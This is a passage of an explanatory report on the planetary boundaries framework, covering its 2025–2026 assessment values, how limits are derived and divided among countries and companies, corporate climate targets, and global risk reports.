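The baseline for the boundaries is the Holocene, the mild and fairly stable period of about 11,700 years in which people took up farming and built cities. For each Earth-system process, researchers choose one or two control variables, which measure how far the process has moved from its Holocene state. They estimate the range in which serious damage becomes likely and place the boundary at the cautious end. For example, carbon dioxide in the air stood at 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialization. Researchers put the danger somewhere between 350 and 450 ppm, so the boundary is 350 and the high-risk line is 450. Risk grows once a boundary is crossed, but disaster does not necessarily follow at once.

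The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has published a yearly assessment since 2024. The newest, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), puts seven of the nine processes outside their boundaries, four of them in the high-risk zone, according to Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026). The boundaries and 2025 values in the table come from *Planetary Health Check 2025*, by Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025). The 2026 readings come from an early version of Globaïa's companion website, *A Living Planet* (2026), so the final figures may differ slightly.

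| Process | Control variable | Boundary | 2025 | 2026 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) | 350 | 423 | 426 | High risk |
| | Extra heating caused by people (watts per square meter) | 1.0 | 2.97 | 3.1 | |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | over 100 | 100 | High risk |
| | Plant growth that people take, as a share of pre-industrial growth | 10% | 30% | 21% | |
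| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 165 | 165 | High risk |
| | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | |
| Novel entities, such as plastics | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | above 0 | no figure | High risk |
| Land use | Original forest that remains | 75% | 59% | 64% | Increasing risk |
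| Fresh water | Land with disturbed streamflow | 12.9% | 22.6% | 22.6% | Increasing risk |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 12.4% | 22.0% | 22% | |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.06 | Safe |
| Ozone layer | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 285.7 | 286 | Safe |

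For forest, aragonite and ozone, a lower number is worse.

Some of the reported changes between the two years, such as the recovery of 5 percent of the world's original forest in twelve months, cannot have actually happened. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns that each edition applies its own definitions, so a reading can change because of revisions in the science.

The number of crossed boundaries rose from three in 2009 to four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025, partly because researchers changed how they measured them. The 2009 boundary for fresh water was 4,000 cubic kilometers of use a year, and the world was well below it. In 2023 Katherine Richardson and colleagues instead measured the share of land where streamflow or soil moisture departs from its pre-industrial range. By that measure, people had crossed the boundary about a century earlier.

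### Deriving the limit for ocean acidification

The ocean absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The dissolved gas forms carbonic acid, which releases hydrogen ions that bind with carbonate. This leaves less carbonate for corals and shellfish, many of which build their skeletons and shells from the mineral aragonite. The control variable, aragonite saturation, compares the carbonate in seawater with the amount that aragonite needs to stay stable. When saturation is below 1, the water corrodes aragonite. Saturation is mostly between 3.3 and 4.0 in the tropics and between 1 and 2 near the poles.

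Researchers set the boundary with a simple rule:

boundary = 0.8 × pre-industrial global average

They set the limit at a 20 percent decline to keep polar waters from becoming corrosive over large areas while leaving tropical waters well supplied. Water becomes corrosive when its saturation falls below 1. With illustrative starting values of 4.0 for tropical water and 1.2 for polar water, a 20 percent decline would leave them at 3.2 and 0.96. Some Arctic surface water is already below 1.

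The 2023 assessment used a pre-industrial average aragonite saturation of 3.44, which gave a boundary of 2.75. The ocean was at 2.81, above the boundary and therefore safe. By 2025, newer model simulations suggested that the pre-industrial average had been 3.57, which raised the boundary to 2.86. Sakschewski and colleagues reported that the ocean, now at 2.84 in a different dataset, had crossed it for the first time. The verdict changed because of the new baseline, under which the 2023 reading would already have been a breach.

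The ocean is becoming more acidic whichever baseline is right, and an independent study in 2025 also concluded that it had crossed the boundary. But if the researchers had chosen 79 percent instead of 80, the boundary would be 2.82 and the ocean would still be inside it. The chemistry does not change abruptly between those two figures. The 2025 assessment also gives two values for the high-risk line, 2.75 in its summary chart and 2.50 in its main table. The discrepancy hardly matters for a general warning, but a ministry required to act at the high-risk line would need to know which value was correct.

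### Global thresholds and local conditions

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Norway warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in China. Long-lived chemicals that destroy ozone also spread worldwide. A single number describes the global state of each of these processes and of ocean acidification. The 2009 paper distinguished them from processes such as land use and freshwater use, which have no known planetary threshold and build up from local changes.

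Rivers would have to return to normal on nearly 10 percent of the world's land to bring streamflow back within its planetary boundary. The location of that land would not affect the global figure, but restoring rivers in Norway would not help farmers in northern China, where water disturbance already exceeds the safe level.

Nitrogen is harder still. Meeting the global limit would require cutting its use from 165 to 62 million tonnes a year, or by 62 percent. Farmers in parts of Asia and Europe apply far more than their crops absorb, while soils in sub-Saharan Africa are losing more nutrients than they receive. An equal cut everywhere would reduce harvests where farmers already use too little.

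Local damage can also occur when a global measure is within its safe limit. The control variable for aerosols is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because an imbalance can shift where rain falls. This difference would be zero if the air in both hemispheres were equally dirty. The world is within the safe limit by this measure, even though South Asia exceeds a regional limit.

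Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank, made this objection more generally in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012). They argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold and that people should weigh the costs and benefits of changing them mostly region by region. Rockström and colleagues maintain that local damage can add up to a global danger, for example when forest loss reduces the carbon that land absorbs. That is a good reason to track the total damage, but it doesn't establish where the limit should be.

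In November 2026, Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed a tenth boundary, covering the world's ice, snow and frozen ground, with a limit for each measure at the edge of its Holocene range. Snow, for example, covered 35.9 million square kilometers in 2024, below the proposed minimum of 38.8 million. Governments cannot regulate snow cover directly and would protect it mainly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which the climate boundary already gives them reason to do.

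### The term in United Nations negotiations

In January 2012, a panel advising United Nations Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon referred to planetary boundaries, and the first draft of the declaration for that June's UN summit on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro used the term. The final text left it out. SciDev.Net, a news site on science and development, reported that some poorer countries feared the concept would push aside poverty reduction and economic development. Latin American scientists had made a similar objection to World3 in Rio in 1971. Observers also told SciDev.Net that the idea was too new for governments to adopt.

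Negotiators again removed the term from drafts of the 2030 Agenda, the plan with 17 Sustainable Development Goals that governments adopted in September 2015. The concept was six years old by then, so its newness explains this removal less well. The adopted text includes a target to minimize the effects of ocean acidification, but it sets no limit on acidification itself.

These deletions support the explanation based on interests. The term alone would not have bound any country to a particular limit, yet some governments resisted it, probably because others might later use it to justify limits on their growth. The form of the proposal may have added to their suspicion, because a global limit without a rule for sharing it leaves poor countries unsure how much of the burden they will carry. A text that reserved room for poor countries to grow might have been more acceptable to them and less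 acceptable to rich countries.

### European and national uses

The European Union did adopt the language. Its 7th Environment Action Programme, which the European Parliament and member governments approved in 2013, was titled "Living well, within the limits of our planet". The 8th, approved in 2022, sets the objective that people live well within planetary boundaries by 2050. These programs are formal decisions, so the wording has more legal weight than it would have had in the Rio declaration.

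However, the 2050 objective contains none of the nine values. Researchers redefined the freshwater boundary in 2023 and raised the acidification limit in 2025, but neither revision changed what the objective required, so this was not instrumental use of the boundaries. The 2022 wording may also be partly symbolic, a scientific description of the general policy direction that the European Green Deal had already set in 2019.

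The EU limits nitrogen through a 1991 directive on water pollution. Farmers in vulnerable areas may generally spread manure containing no more than 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year, and inspectors can use a farm's records to check compliance. The directive predates the planetary boundaries framework by 18 years and does not use the global limit of 62 million tonnes.

European officials follow the research. When the 2025 assessment came out, the European Commission's environment department published an article, *Ocean acidification* (2025), on the finding that the world had crossed a seventh boundary. Passing on a warning like this is a sign of conceptual use.

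Tiina Häyhä and Albert Norström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre list other government uses in a chapter of *Planetary Health Check 2025*. Dutch researchers translated the boundaries to the national level to assess the country's environmental goals, and Belgium did so to assess climate and environmental risks. New Zealand's environment ministry commissioned a study in 2020 to inform its policies and targets. Each effort produced an assessment, but Häyhä and Norström do not identify a target, budget or law that changed as a result. New Zealand is the most promising case for finding a policy effect, because the ministry itself requested the study, but showing one would require comparing its targets before and after.

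The same chapter describes the Paris Agreement's temperature limit, which has a separate history, as consistent with the framework, and the 2022 global biodiversity agreement as closely aligned with it. These similarities are weak evidence that the framework influenced either agreement, since negotiators and boundary researchers draw on much of the same science. The biodiversity agreement's best-known target, protecting 30 percent of land and sea by 2030, is not one of the boundary values. A chart in the chapter matches ten treaties to the nine processes, but only the Paris Agreement is more recent than the 2009 paper.

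### The ozone treaty

Supporters of the framework often cite the ozone layer as evidence that governments can keep the world within a boundary. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) presents the ozone layer's recovery as proof that people can defend these limits when they act together. Sangomla reports that the recovery has slowed and that ozone is still below its mid-20th-century level, but ozone remains the clearest success among the nine boundaries. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty responsible for the recovery, in 1987, 22 years before the framework existed. The recovery is therefore good evidence that a global limit can work, but it doesn't show that the planetary boundaries framework helped.

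The treaty also regulated a different quantity. The boundary concerns ozone in the stratosphere, which no government controls directly. Negotiators in Montreal limited the chemicals that destroy it, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. For each country, they defined

consumption = production + imports − exports

and weighted every chemical by its power to destroy ozone. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, had a total of 140. The original treaty required industrialized countries to halve their 1986 totals by the end of the 1990s. This country could reach 70 by giving up CFC-113 entirely and cutting CFC-11 by 30 tonnes. (The tonnages are illustrative.)

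The treaty met all five conditions. It was addressed to governments, measured the chemicals in weighted tonnes, and set a limit of half the 1986 total. Industrialized countries shared the task by making equal percentage cuts, and developing countries that used little had ten more years to comply. Governments had to report their figures every year. Members also stopped buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped selling to them, which made staying out expensive. Amendments soon turned the cuts into a phase-out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for it.

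Commercial interests also unusually favored an agreement. A few companies made most CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter of world output, and the largest producers could expect to sell the substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, so scientific certainty was less important than it might seem.

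Nitrogen also has a numerical limit, and the 62 percent cut needed to meet it is not much deeper than the 50 percent in the original Montreal Protocol. But hundreds of millions of farmers use nitrogen, and it has no substitute because plants cannot grow without it. Even a treaty written as carefully as the Montreal Protocol would face that problem, though a better control variable could reduce it. Sakschewski and colleagues propose measuring the surplus, the nitrogen that remains in the environment after the harvest. Farmers can reduce this surplus without necessarily growing less food.

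### What the critics and the authors can show

*The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (2020), by environmental governance researchers Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim, reviews the framework's first decade. It credits the framework with generating academic debate and shaping research projects and policy recommendations worldwide. It also examines criticism from Earth scientists, development researchers and scholars who study how science works.

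One political objection is that choosing a boundary means choosing how much risk to accept. The ocean acidification boundary, for example, allows aragonite saturation to fall 20 percent below its preindustrial level. Scientists can estimate the effects of a 15, 20 or 25 percent decline, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose among these for everyone. Development researchers object that the planet can be within its limits while many people remain poor. The economist Kate Raworth tried to answer this with "doughnut economics", which adds a minimum standard of living to the environmental limits. These objections don't make the measurements wrong, but they help explain why governments might accept the science and decline the limits.

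Rockström and colleagues defended the framework in a 2024 review, *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth*, writing that businesses had adopted it and that it had informed policy across the world. They also listed several fields of research and new concepts that it had inspired. This is strong evidence of conceptual use. United Nations negotiators had twice removed the term, yet within 13 years of the first paper it was part of a formal EU objective. But "informed policy" can describe either a law that depends on a boundary value or a strategy that mentions the term in its introduction. The uses that Häyhä and Norström collected a year after the review are mostly assessments, guiding visions and voluntary efforts.

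The deletions that critics cite from 2012 and 2015 prove that governments refused to endorse the term, but negotiators who struck it out may still have learned something from it. To show instrumental use, the framework's supporters would need a case where a government had to revise a rule because researchers moved a boundary, as they did for the ocean in 2025. That could happen only if the government had first accepted a share of the global limit. Häyhä and Norström say that dividing the remaining space is a political and moral question as well as a technical one.

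## Dividing global environmental limits among countries and companies

A government that wanted to accept its share of a global limit would first have to calculate that share, which researchers call downscaling. The planetary boundaries describe the planet as a whole and were not designed for single countries, but most environmental policy is national. Lind and Andersen (2024) compared ten national studies in *From global to national boundaries*, written for the Danish think tank Concito. The earliest study dates from 2013, four years after the first boundaries paper.

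### From a global limit to a national share

Dao and Friot (2025), in *Planetary Boundaries: designing (fair?) limits to assess performance at the country level*, treat downscaling as a series of choices. For nitrogen and a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the main ones look like this:

1. Choose a limit. The nitrogen boundary is 62 million tonnes a year, a value that did not change in the 2026 assessment.
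2. Convert the limit into an amount that people can use or emit. Nitrogen needs no conversion, because the boundary already counts what farming adds each year.
3. Choose a sharing rule. If the world's 8.2 billion people have equal shares, each gets about 7.6 kilograms, and the country gets 76,000 tonnes.
4. Decide whose use to count. Territorial accounting covers nitrogen used inside the country. Consumption accounting covers the nitrogen behind everything its residents buy.
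5. Compare the share with actual use. If the country causes 0.2 percent of the world total of 165 million tonnes, it uses 330,000 tonnes, more than four times its equal share.

The conversion in step two can replace the original limit with a different one. The climate boundary is a concentration of 350 parts per million, which the atmosphere passed in the last century, so it leaves no emissions to divide. Many of the studies that Lind and Andersen compared start from the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, which allow between 400 and 550 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 1.5°C of warming and about 1,000 billion for 2°C. Those totals are more generous than the boundary, and they are based on temperatures that governments negotiated rather than on a limit that scientists chose.

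Step four matters most for countries that trade a lot of food:

consumption = use at home − use for exports + use abroad for imports

If the country's farmers use 60,000 tonnes of nitrogen to grow food for export, and foreign farmers use 110,000 tonnes to grow the food it imports, counting nitrogen by consumption raises the country's total from 330,000 to 380,000 tonnes. (The trade figures are illustrative.) Under territorial accounting, the country could reduce its recorded nitrogen use by closing farms and importing more food, even if global use stayed the same.

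### Five ways to share 62 million tonnes

A sharing rule can divide either what the world may still use or what it has to give up. For nitrogen, the first amount is 62 million tonnes and the second is 103 million, the difference between current use and the limit. Suppose the country produces 0.3 percent of the world's economic output and has caused 0.25 percent of its nitrogen use since 1960. (Both figures are illustrative.)

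| Rule | What it divides | Country's share | Allowance (tonnes) | Cut from current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | The limit, by population | 0.12% | 76,000 | 77% |
| Grandfathering | The limit, by current use | 0.2% | 124,000 | 62% |
| Economic value added | The limit, by economic output | 0.3% | 186,000 | 44% |
| Historical responsibility | The cut, by past use | 0.25% | 72,500 | 78% |
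| Ability to pay | The cut, by economic output | 0.3% | 21,000 | 94% |

The largest allowance is almost nine times the smallest, and both are calculated from the same economic figure. The value-added rule gives a large economy more nitrogen because it produces more, while the ability-to-pay rule gives it a larger share of the cut because it can afford to do more. If the country produced 0.4 percent of world output, its share of the cut would be 412,000 tonnes, which is more than it uses. Its allowance would then be negative, and it would have to pay for reductions elsewhere.

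If the count of past use began in 1990 and the country's share came to 0.22 percent, its allowance under historical responsibility would rise from 72,500 to about 103,000 tonnes. Dao and Friot cite a comparison of climate studies which found that such changes to a rule's details can shift a country's share as much as switching to another principle.

By comparison, differences in the scientific limit have changed the country's share less. Biermann and Kim report that the 2009 boundary for nitrogen was 35 million tonnes, on a somewhat different measure. An equal share of that would have given the country 43,000 tonnes. The Human Quest's *Nitrogen and Phosphorus Cycles* puts the high-risk line at 82 million tonnes, which would allow the country 100,000 tonnes.

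There is a reasonable case for each rule. Equal shares are easy to explain and are the usual choice in national studies, but they don't account for how much people need or what they can grow. Grandfathering, which bases shares on current use, avoids abruptly changing countries' positions relative to one another and makes heavy users more likely to sign an agreement. But it also rewards them for having used so much. The environmental policy institute IGSD (2023) quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, as noting that critics consider the rule biased against developing countries and morally "perverse". Yet the equal percentage cuts that the Montreal Protocol required of industrialized countries were a form of grandfathering.

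### How far science can narrow the choice

Scientists can rule out some combinations of limit and sharing rule. The Earth Commission is an international group of scientists that proposes limits to protect people as well as the planet. *Translating Earth system boundaries for cities and businesses* (Bai, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), written as part of its work, reviewed 40 downscaling studies and found 11 sharing rules. Besides the five in the table, some put basic needs or poor countries' development first, and others reward clean producers or companies that employ many people.

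Bai and colleagues propose a protocol for choosing among them. Researchers first convert the limit into quantities that people control, a step they call transcription. They then divide the total and adjust the results for fairness and local conditions. Finally, they check that the separate targets add up to the limit.

Physical facts guide some of these decisions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that past emissions still use up part of the global limit, which is a good reason to count them. A rule based on historical responsibility makes little sense for river water, because rain refills a river each year and one country's heavy use a decade ago leaves no less for its neighbor now. The people in a river basin can share its water among themselves, but that rewards regions with plenty of rain and few residents. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing each region's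 use with an equal share of the world total, and following whichever target is stricter.

After these steps, several rules usually remain, and Bai and colleagues accept that the choice among them depends on what people consider fair. Dao and Friot likewise conclude that choosing a country's share is more an ethical or political decision than a scientific one. Science therefore does not set the share, but it largely determines the limit, which also includes a judgment about how much risk to accept. Once everyone has agreed on a rule, calculating each share is arithmetic. In the example, every rule requires the country to cut its nitrogen use by at least 44 percent, so its government could start cutting before the argument about fairness is over.

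That argument still has to end with everyone using the same rule. In a world of two countries, suppose one has 20 percent of the people and 60 percent of the nitrogen use, and the other has 80 percent of the people and 40 percent of the use. If the first chooses grandfathering and the second chooses equal shares per person, they claim 60 and 80 percent of the limit. If each uses all it claims, both can say they are within their share, but together they exceed the limit by 40 percent. Lind and Andersen warn that national assessments may not add up for this reason.

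### What national studies found

The most thorough test of the rules is a set of 36 calculations of Europe's share of the global limits, published in 2020 by the European Environment Agency and Switzerland's environment office. The calculations used 15 methods to apply six principles. Dao and Friot, who worked on the project's background report, summarize the results. Dividing the limits by current population gave Europe 9.2 percent. The median share was 4.1 percent when the calculation favored poor countries' right to develop and 12.5 percent when it accepted current use and territory. Individual results ranged from −3.9 to 21 percent.

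In Lind and Andersen's table, the median for equality is 8.1 percent. This is lower than the result of simply dividing by population, probably because some of the equality calculations also count people in other years, and Europe's share of the world population is shrinking. For land, the rules allow Europe to use between 0.5 and 4.1 million square kilometers for crops, buildings and similar purposes.

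A 2018 Dutch study found that the choice of rule could determine whether a country was within its limit. The Netherlands uses 0.05 hectares of cropland per person at home, but 0.38 when imports are included. Its allowance is between 0.1 and 0.5 hectares, depending on the rule. It is therefore within its limit under territorial accounting. Under consumption accounting, it exceeds its limit with equal shares but not with grandfathering. For carbon dioxide, the Dutch allowance ranged from 1.9 tonnes per person with grandfathering to −6.6 tonnes under a rule that put poor countries' development first.

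New Zealand's result depended less on the accounting method. Its carbon dioxide emissions were 7 tonnes per person by territorial accounting and 9 by consumption, so meeting the strict limit of 0.66 tonnes would take a cut of more than 90 percent either way. Another calculation in the study divided the global limits by land area instead of population. This roughly triples New Zealand's share, because the country has about 0.06 percent of the world's people but 0.2 percent of its land.

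Public bodies were involved in much of this work. New Zealand's environment ministry commissioned its study, researchers wrote the 2013 Swedish study for the country's environmental protection agency, and the Dutch study came from PBL, the national environmental assessment agency. But Lind and Andersen found that the ten assessments had "little or no political involvement", and they name no law or official target that relies on a calculated share. They compared methods and did not trace later policy, so they may have missed some uses. Still, a ministry given a range from −6.6 to 1.9 tonnes has to choose a principle before it can use any number in the range, and elected politicians took little part in that choice.

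### Climate targets for companies

Companies have gone further than governments in adopting targets of this kind. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity, checks whether a company's emission targets are consistent with global climate goals. Its partners include the United Nations Global Compact and the conservation group WWF.

A company can begin by announcing a commitment, which gives it 24 months to get a target approved. It measures its direct emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2), and those from its suppliers and the use of its products (scope 3). It then calculates a target with one of SBTi's methods and submits it for validation. Validation covers only how ambitious the target is, not how the company will meet it (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025, *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*).

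One of SBTi's main methods, absolute contraction, requires companies to cut their emissions at the same rate, which is again grandfathering. If the cut is 40 percent, a steelmaker that emits a million tonnes may still emit 600,000. A new competitor with a cleaner process and emissions of 10,000 tonnes may emit only 6,000, even if its growth would replace dirtier steel. A paper in *Science* by Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues similarly objects that judging companies by their emissions can favor established firms and hinder innovation (reported in Dunning, *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action*). SBTi's other main method sets targets for whole sectors, usually per tonne of product, which leaves more room for a clean newcomer. The label "science-based" describes the global pathway behind a target better than the division among companies.

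Dividing limits by spending also has problems. *Sharing the safe operating space* first gives each person a share of a global limit, then divides these shares among industries according to what people spend. If food took 15 percent of spending, the food industry would get just 15 percent of the nitrogen allowance, even though the boundary covers only nitrogen used in farming.

SBTi's *Trend Tracker 2025* (2026) counted 9,764 companies with validated targets at the end of 2025, up 40 percent from a year earlier. Of these, 2,325 also had validated net-zero targets, which commit them to cut nearly all their emissions and remove the rest from the air. The total passed 10,000 in January 2026 and had passed 11,000 by June. More than half of the companies at the end of 2025 were small or medium-sized firms or financial institutions, and only 255 were in energy and utilities, the sectors where much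 of the world's carbon dioxide originates.

SBTi published a new version of its net-zero standard in June 2026, after two public consultations in 2025. Companies can use it from early 2027 and must use it for new targets after January 2028. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), all companies must set separate targets for scope 1 and scope 2. Scope 3 targets become optional for a category of mostly smaller companies in poorer countries. Larger companies must publish a plan for meeting their targets, have outsiders check their data and, from 2035, pay for the removal of some of the carbon dioxide they still emit.

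The new standard also measures progress from the most recent year with full data instead of an earlier one. This may address a weakness in the old approach. Sun and colleagues cite research which found that companies had met many targets within the year of approval, but did not establish whether they had acted quickly or were getting credit for earlier cuts. However, a recent starting point can penalize companies that cut early, since they have fewer cheap reductions left.

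### Targets for nature

A sister organization, the Science Based Targets Network (SBTN), covers other environmental limits. It released its first methods, for land and fresh water, in May 2023. A company works out where it and its suppliers do the most damage, chooses which places to address first, and then sets targets. Independent experts review the results, according to SBTN's report on its validation pilot (2024).

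Far fewer companies participate than for climate. In *Reflections and progress from SBTN in 2025*, SBTN counted more than 50 validated targets for land and fresh water and over 150 companies preparing to set targets. The network also launched its first ocean targets that year. In February 2026 it announced the first freshwater target for a real estate company, the shopping center owner Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield. By June, companies including Adidas, Danone and H&M were preparing to test expanded freshwater targets, according to SBTN's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

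The difference from climate is partly due to timing, since SBTi validated its first climate targets years earlier. The work is also harder because it depends on location. A clothing company can add up its carbon dioxide emissions without knowing where each tonne came from, but to set a water target it has to know which river its cotton suppliers use and how much water can safely be taken from it.

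### Whether targets reduce emissions

Companies with targets do tend to cut their emissions faster than others. SBTi reported such a difference for 2015 to 2021, but the comparison does not show that the targets caused it. Suppose one company has been cutting its emissions by 5 percent a year and another by 1 percent. The first adopts a target, and both carry on as before. A simple comparison would credit the target with 4 points a year. Researchers therefore compare changes:

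effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

Neither company changed its pace, so the estimated effect is zero.

Sun and colleagues applied this method to more than 700 companies, matching those that adopted SBTi targets with similar ones that didn't. Companies with better records were more likely to adopt targets. A small group of early adopters improved four to five years later, but adopters as a whole showed no consistent effect. In some tests, the cleanest 20 or 25 percent of companies cut more aggressively after adopting a target, while the worst performers did not improve. Most adopters had set their targets only in 2020 or 2021, so a slow effect could still appear.

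Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, studied companies' pledges to reach net zero around 2050, whether or not SBTi had validated them. In their sample of 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries, the number with such pledges rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They found little evidence that companies made large or immediate emissions cuts after adopting a pledge. Most of their estimates pointed toward lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve, but often starting shortly before the company announced its pledge, so the pledge may be one sign of a change already under way.

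By contrast, Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, identify science-based targets as a significant cause of emission cuts in a global sample of companies. They also find that a company's past emissions are the best predictor of its future ones, which makes it difficult to separate a target's effect from the path the company was already on.

SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* cites early research suggesting that companies with targets initially spend 60 to 64 percent more a year on climate projects. It also reports that 90 percent of surveyed companies said targets had a positive effect on their climate ambition. The spending is better evidence than the survey, since few companies would say their own target had no effect. On balance, the studies suggest that targets have a modest effect that takes several years, mostly in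 companies that were already doing fairly well. That would be disappointing for the climate, because the worst performers have the most to cut.

### Missed and withdrawn targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with emission targets for 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped mentioning their targets without reporting the outcome. Some of the 320 had replaced the target with a more ambitious one, but among those that had promised to cut total emissions, 63 percent would have missed their target. If the same was true of all 320, about 290 companies missed their targets, which is 28 percent of the total rather than the 9 percent known to have failed.

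These companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors or drop in environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved both ratings and media coverage. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, so the bad publicity went to companies that had been honest about it. Many of the 2020 targets predate SBTi's rise, and a target validated by SBTi is harder to abandon unnoticed.

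Until February 2023, when companies missed the 24-month deadline, SBTi silently removed them from its public list, according to *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* (2025). Since then, it has labeled them "commitment removed". Swissinfo's *Swiss firms among those leaving corporate climate initiative* counted 893 companies that had left, 7 percent of all that had signed up, including the insurers Swiss Re and Zurich. Most had failed to submit a target in time. Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice* reports that of 239 companies whose net-zero commitments SBTi had removed, only 17 had a validated target about a year later. Some had chosen other standards or were waiting for SBTi's new one.

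Companies can also change targets they have already set. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* reports that the bank UBS postponed a target from 2025 to 2035 and that the American retailer Tractor Supply dropped all its climate targets, which it announced as the last item in a list of five.

SBTi's new standard should make it harder for targets to disappear, because a company must report at the end of each five-year cycle whether it met its targets, and larger companies need an outside check. Companies do not have to meet their targets, but they must pursue them on a "best-efforts basis", as Watson (2026) explains in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. Joining remains voluntary. SBTi will start validating targets under the new standard in early 2027, so the first end-of-cycle assessments are due around 2032.

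## Global risk reports and what officials did with them

Governments and companies can measure carbon dioxide and nitrogen, so they can at least argue about how to divide them. The main reports on global risks mostly concern events, such as wars, pandemics and blackouts, which have no worldwide total to divide. Like the *Global 2000 Report*, they describe where the world may be heading and leave others to decide how to respond. A pandemic, one of the dangers they list, began in 2020, so the warnings can be compared with what governments had prepared.

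### Surveys and hazard models

The best known of these reports is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the 21st in a yearly series from the foundation that hosts the Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Its rankings come from 1,302 usable responses to a survey of experts in August and September 2025. Respondents chose which of 33 risks was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, then rated the severity of each over two and ten years from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the ratings. To map the links between risks, the Forum gave each respondent ten risks at random and asked which others each would trigger. The map omits links that fewer than a quarter of respondents named, so it would leave out a link known only to epidemiologists but include one that many respondents wrongly believed in.

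Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes tariffs and sanctions against rivals, ranked first for 2026 with 18 percent of the votes, from about 234 people. Respondents ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years.

The United Nations has run a similar survey twice. It reported that in the 2026 edition, 1,300 respondents from 155 countries rated 28 risks and considered inaction on climate change the most important. More than a third expected a large-scale war within a year. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), reprinted from the UN's news service, reported that war had climbed 16 places in the rankings. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) specified that this was the ranking for imminence. War ranked tenth in importance in 2024,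 so it could not have climbed 16 places on that list. Respondents also ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 for how well international institutions are prepared.

Small differences in opinion can move a risk several places in a ranking. In the first survey, by the United Nations (2024), new pandemics ranked 12th in importance with a score of 32.1, and AI and frontier technologies ranked 17th with 31.0.

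The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) combines case studies with models that simulate many possible floods, storms and earthquakes. Such models estimate

average yearly loss = sum of (yearly chance of each event × its cost)

A city can compare the price of a flood wall with the average yearly loss the wall would prevent, but not with a severity rating of 5 out of 7. Suppose the city has a 10 percent chance each year of a flood that costs $1 billion and a 1 percent chance of one that costs $10 billion. Each adds $100 million to the average yearly loss, so a wall that stops only the smaller flood would save $100 million a year on average.

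UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2025* puts direct disaster costs at about $202 billion a year, and the total at more than $2.3 trillion when cascading and ecosystem costs are included. These indirect costs make up over 90 percent of the total and are much harder to measure than damage to a flooded house.

### How one failure becomes many

Other researchers have tried to explain how a small failure can cause large indirect losses. *Future Global Shocks* (2011), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examined pandemics, cyberattacks, financial crises and solar storms as events that could disrupt several continents. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, argued in *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013) that small causes can make tightly connected networks collapse. He recommended building break points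 into these networks, much as foresters cut firebreaks.

Suppose five power lines supply a region. Each can carry 100 units and normally carries 85. When one fails, the other four have to carry its load as well:

load on each remaining line = 5 × 85 ÷ 4 = 106

All four are now overloaded and fail too. If each line had normally carried 80 units, five fewer than it did, the other four would have carried exactly 100 each and held.

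A firebreak would split the lines into separate groups of two and three. At 85 units, a failure would bring down only its own group, so the region would lose two or three lines instead of five. At 80 units, the split makes things worse, because neither group can absorb a failure that all five lines together could survive. With the firebreak, the region avoids a total blackout but has more partial ones.

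The alternative is spare capacity. Five lines sharing a load can survive the loss of any one if each carries no more than 80 percent of its capacity. Grid operators similarly plan for the loss of any single major component. After a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards in 2005. A diagnosis about a network could become a policy instrument in this case because grid operators control the load and a regulator can penalize them.

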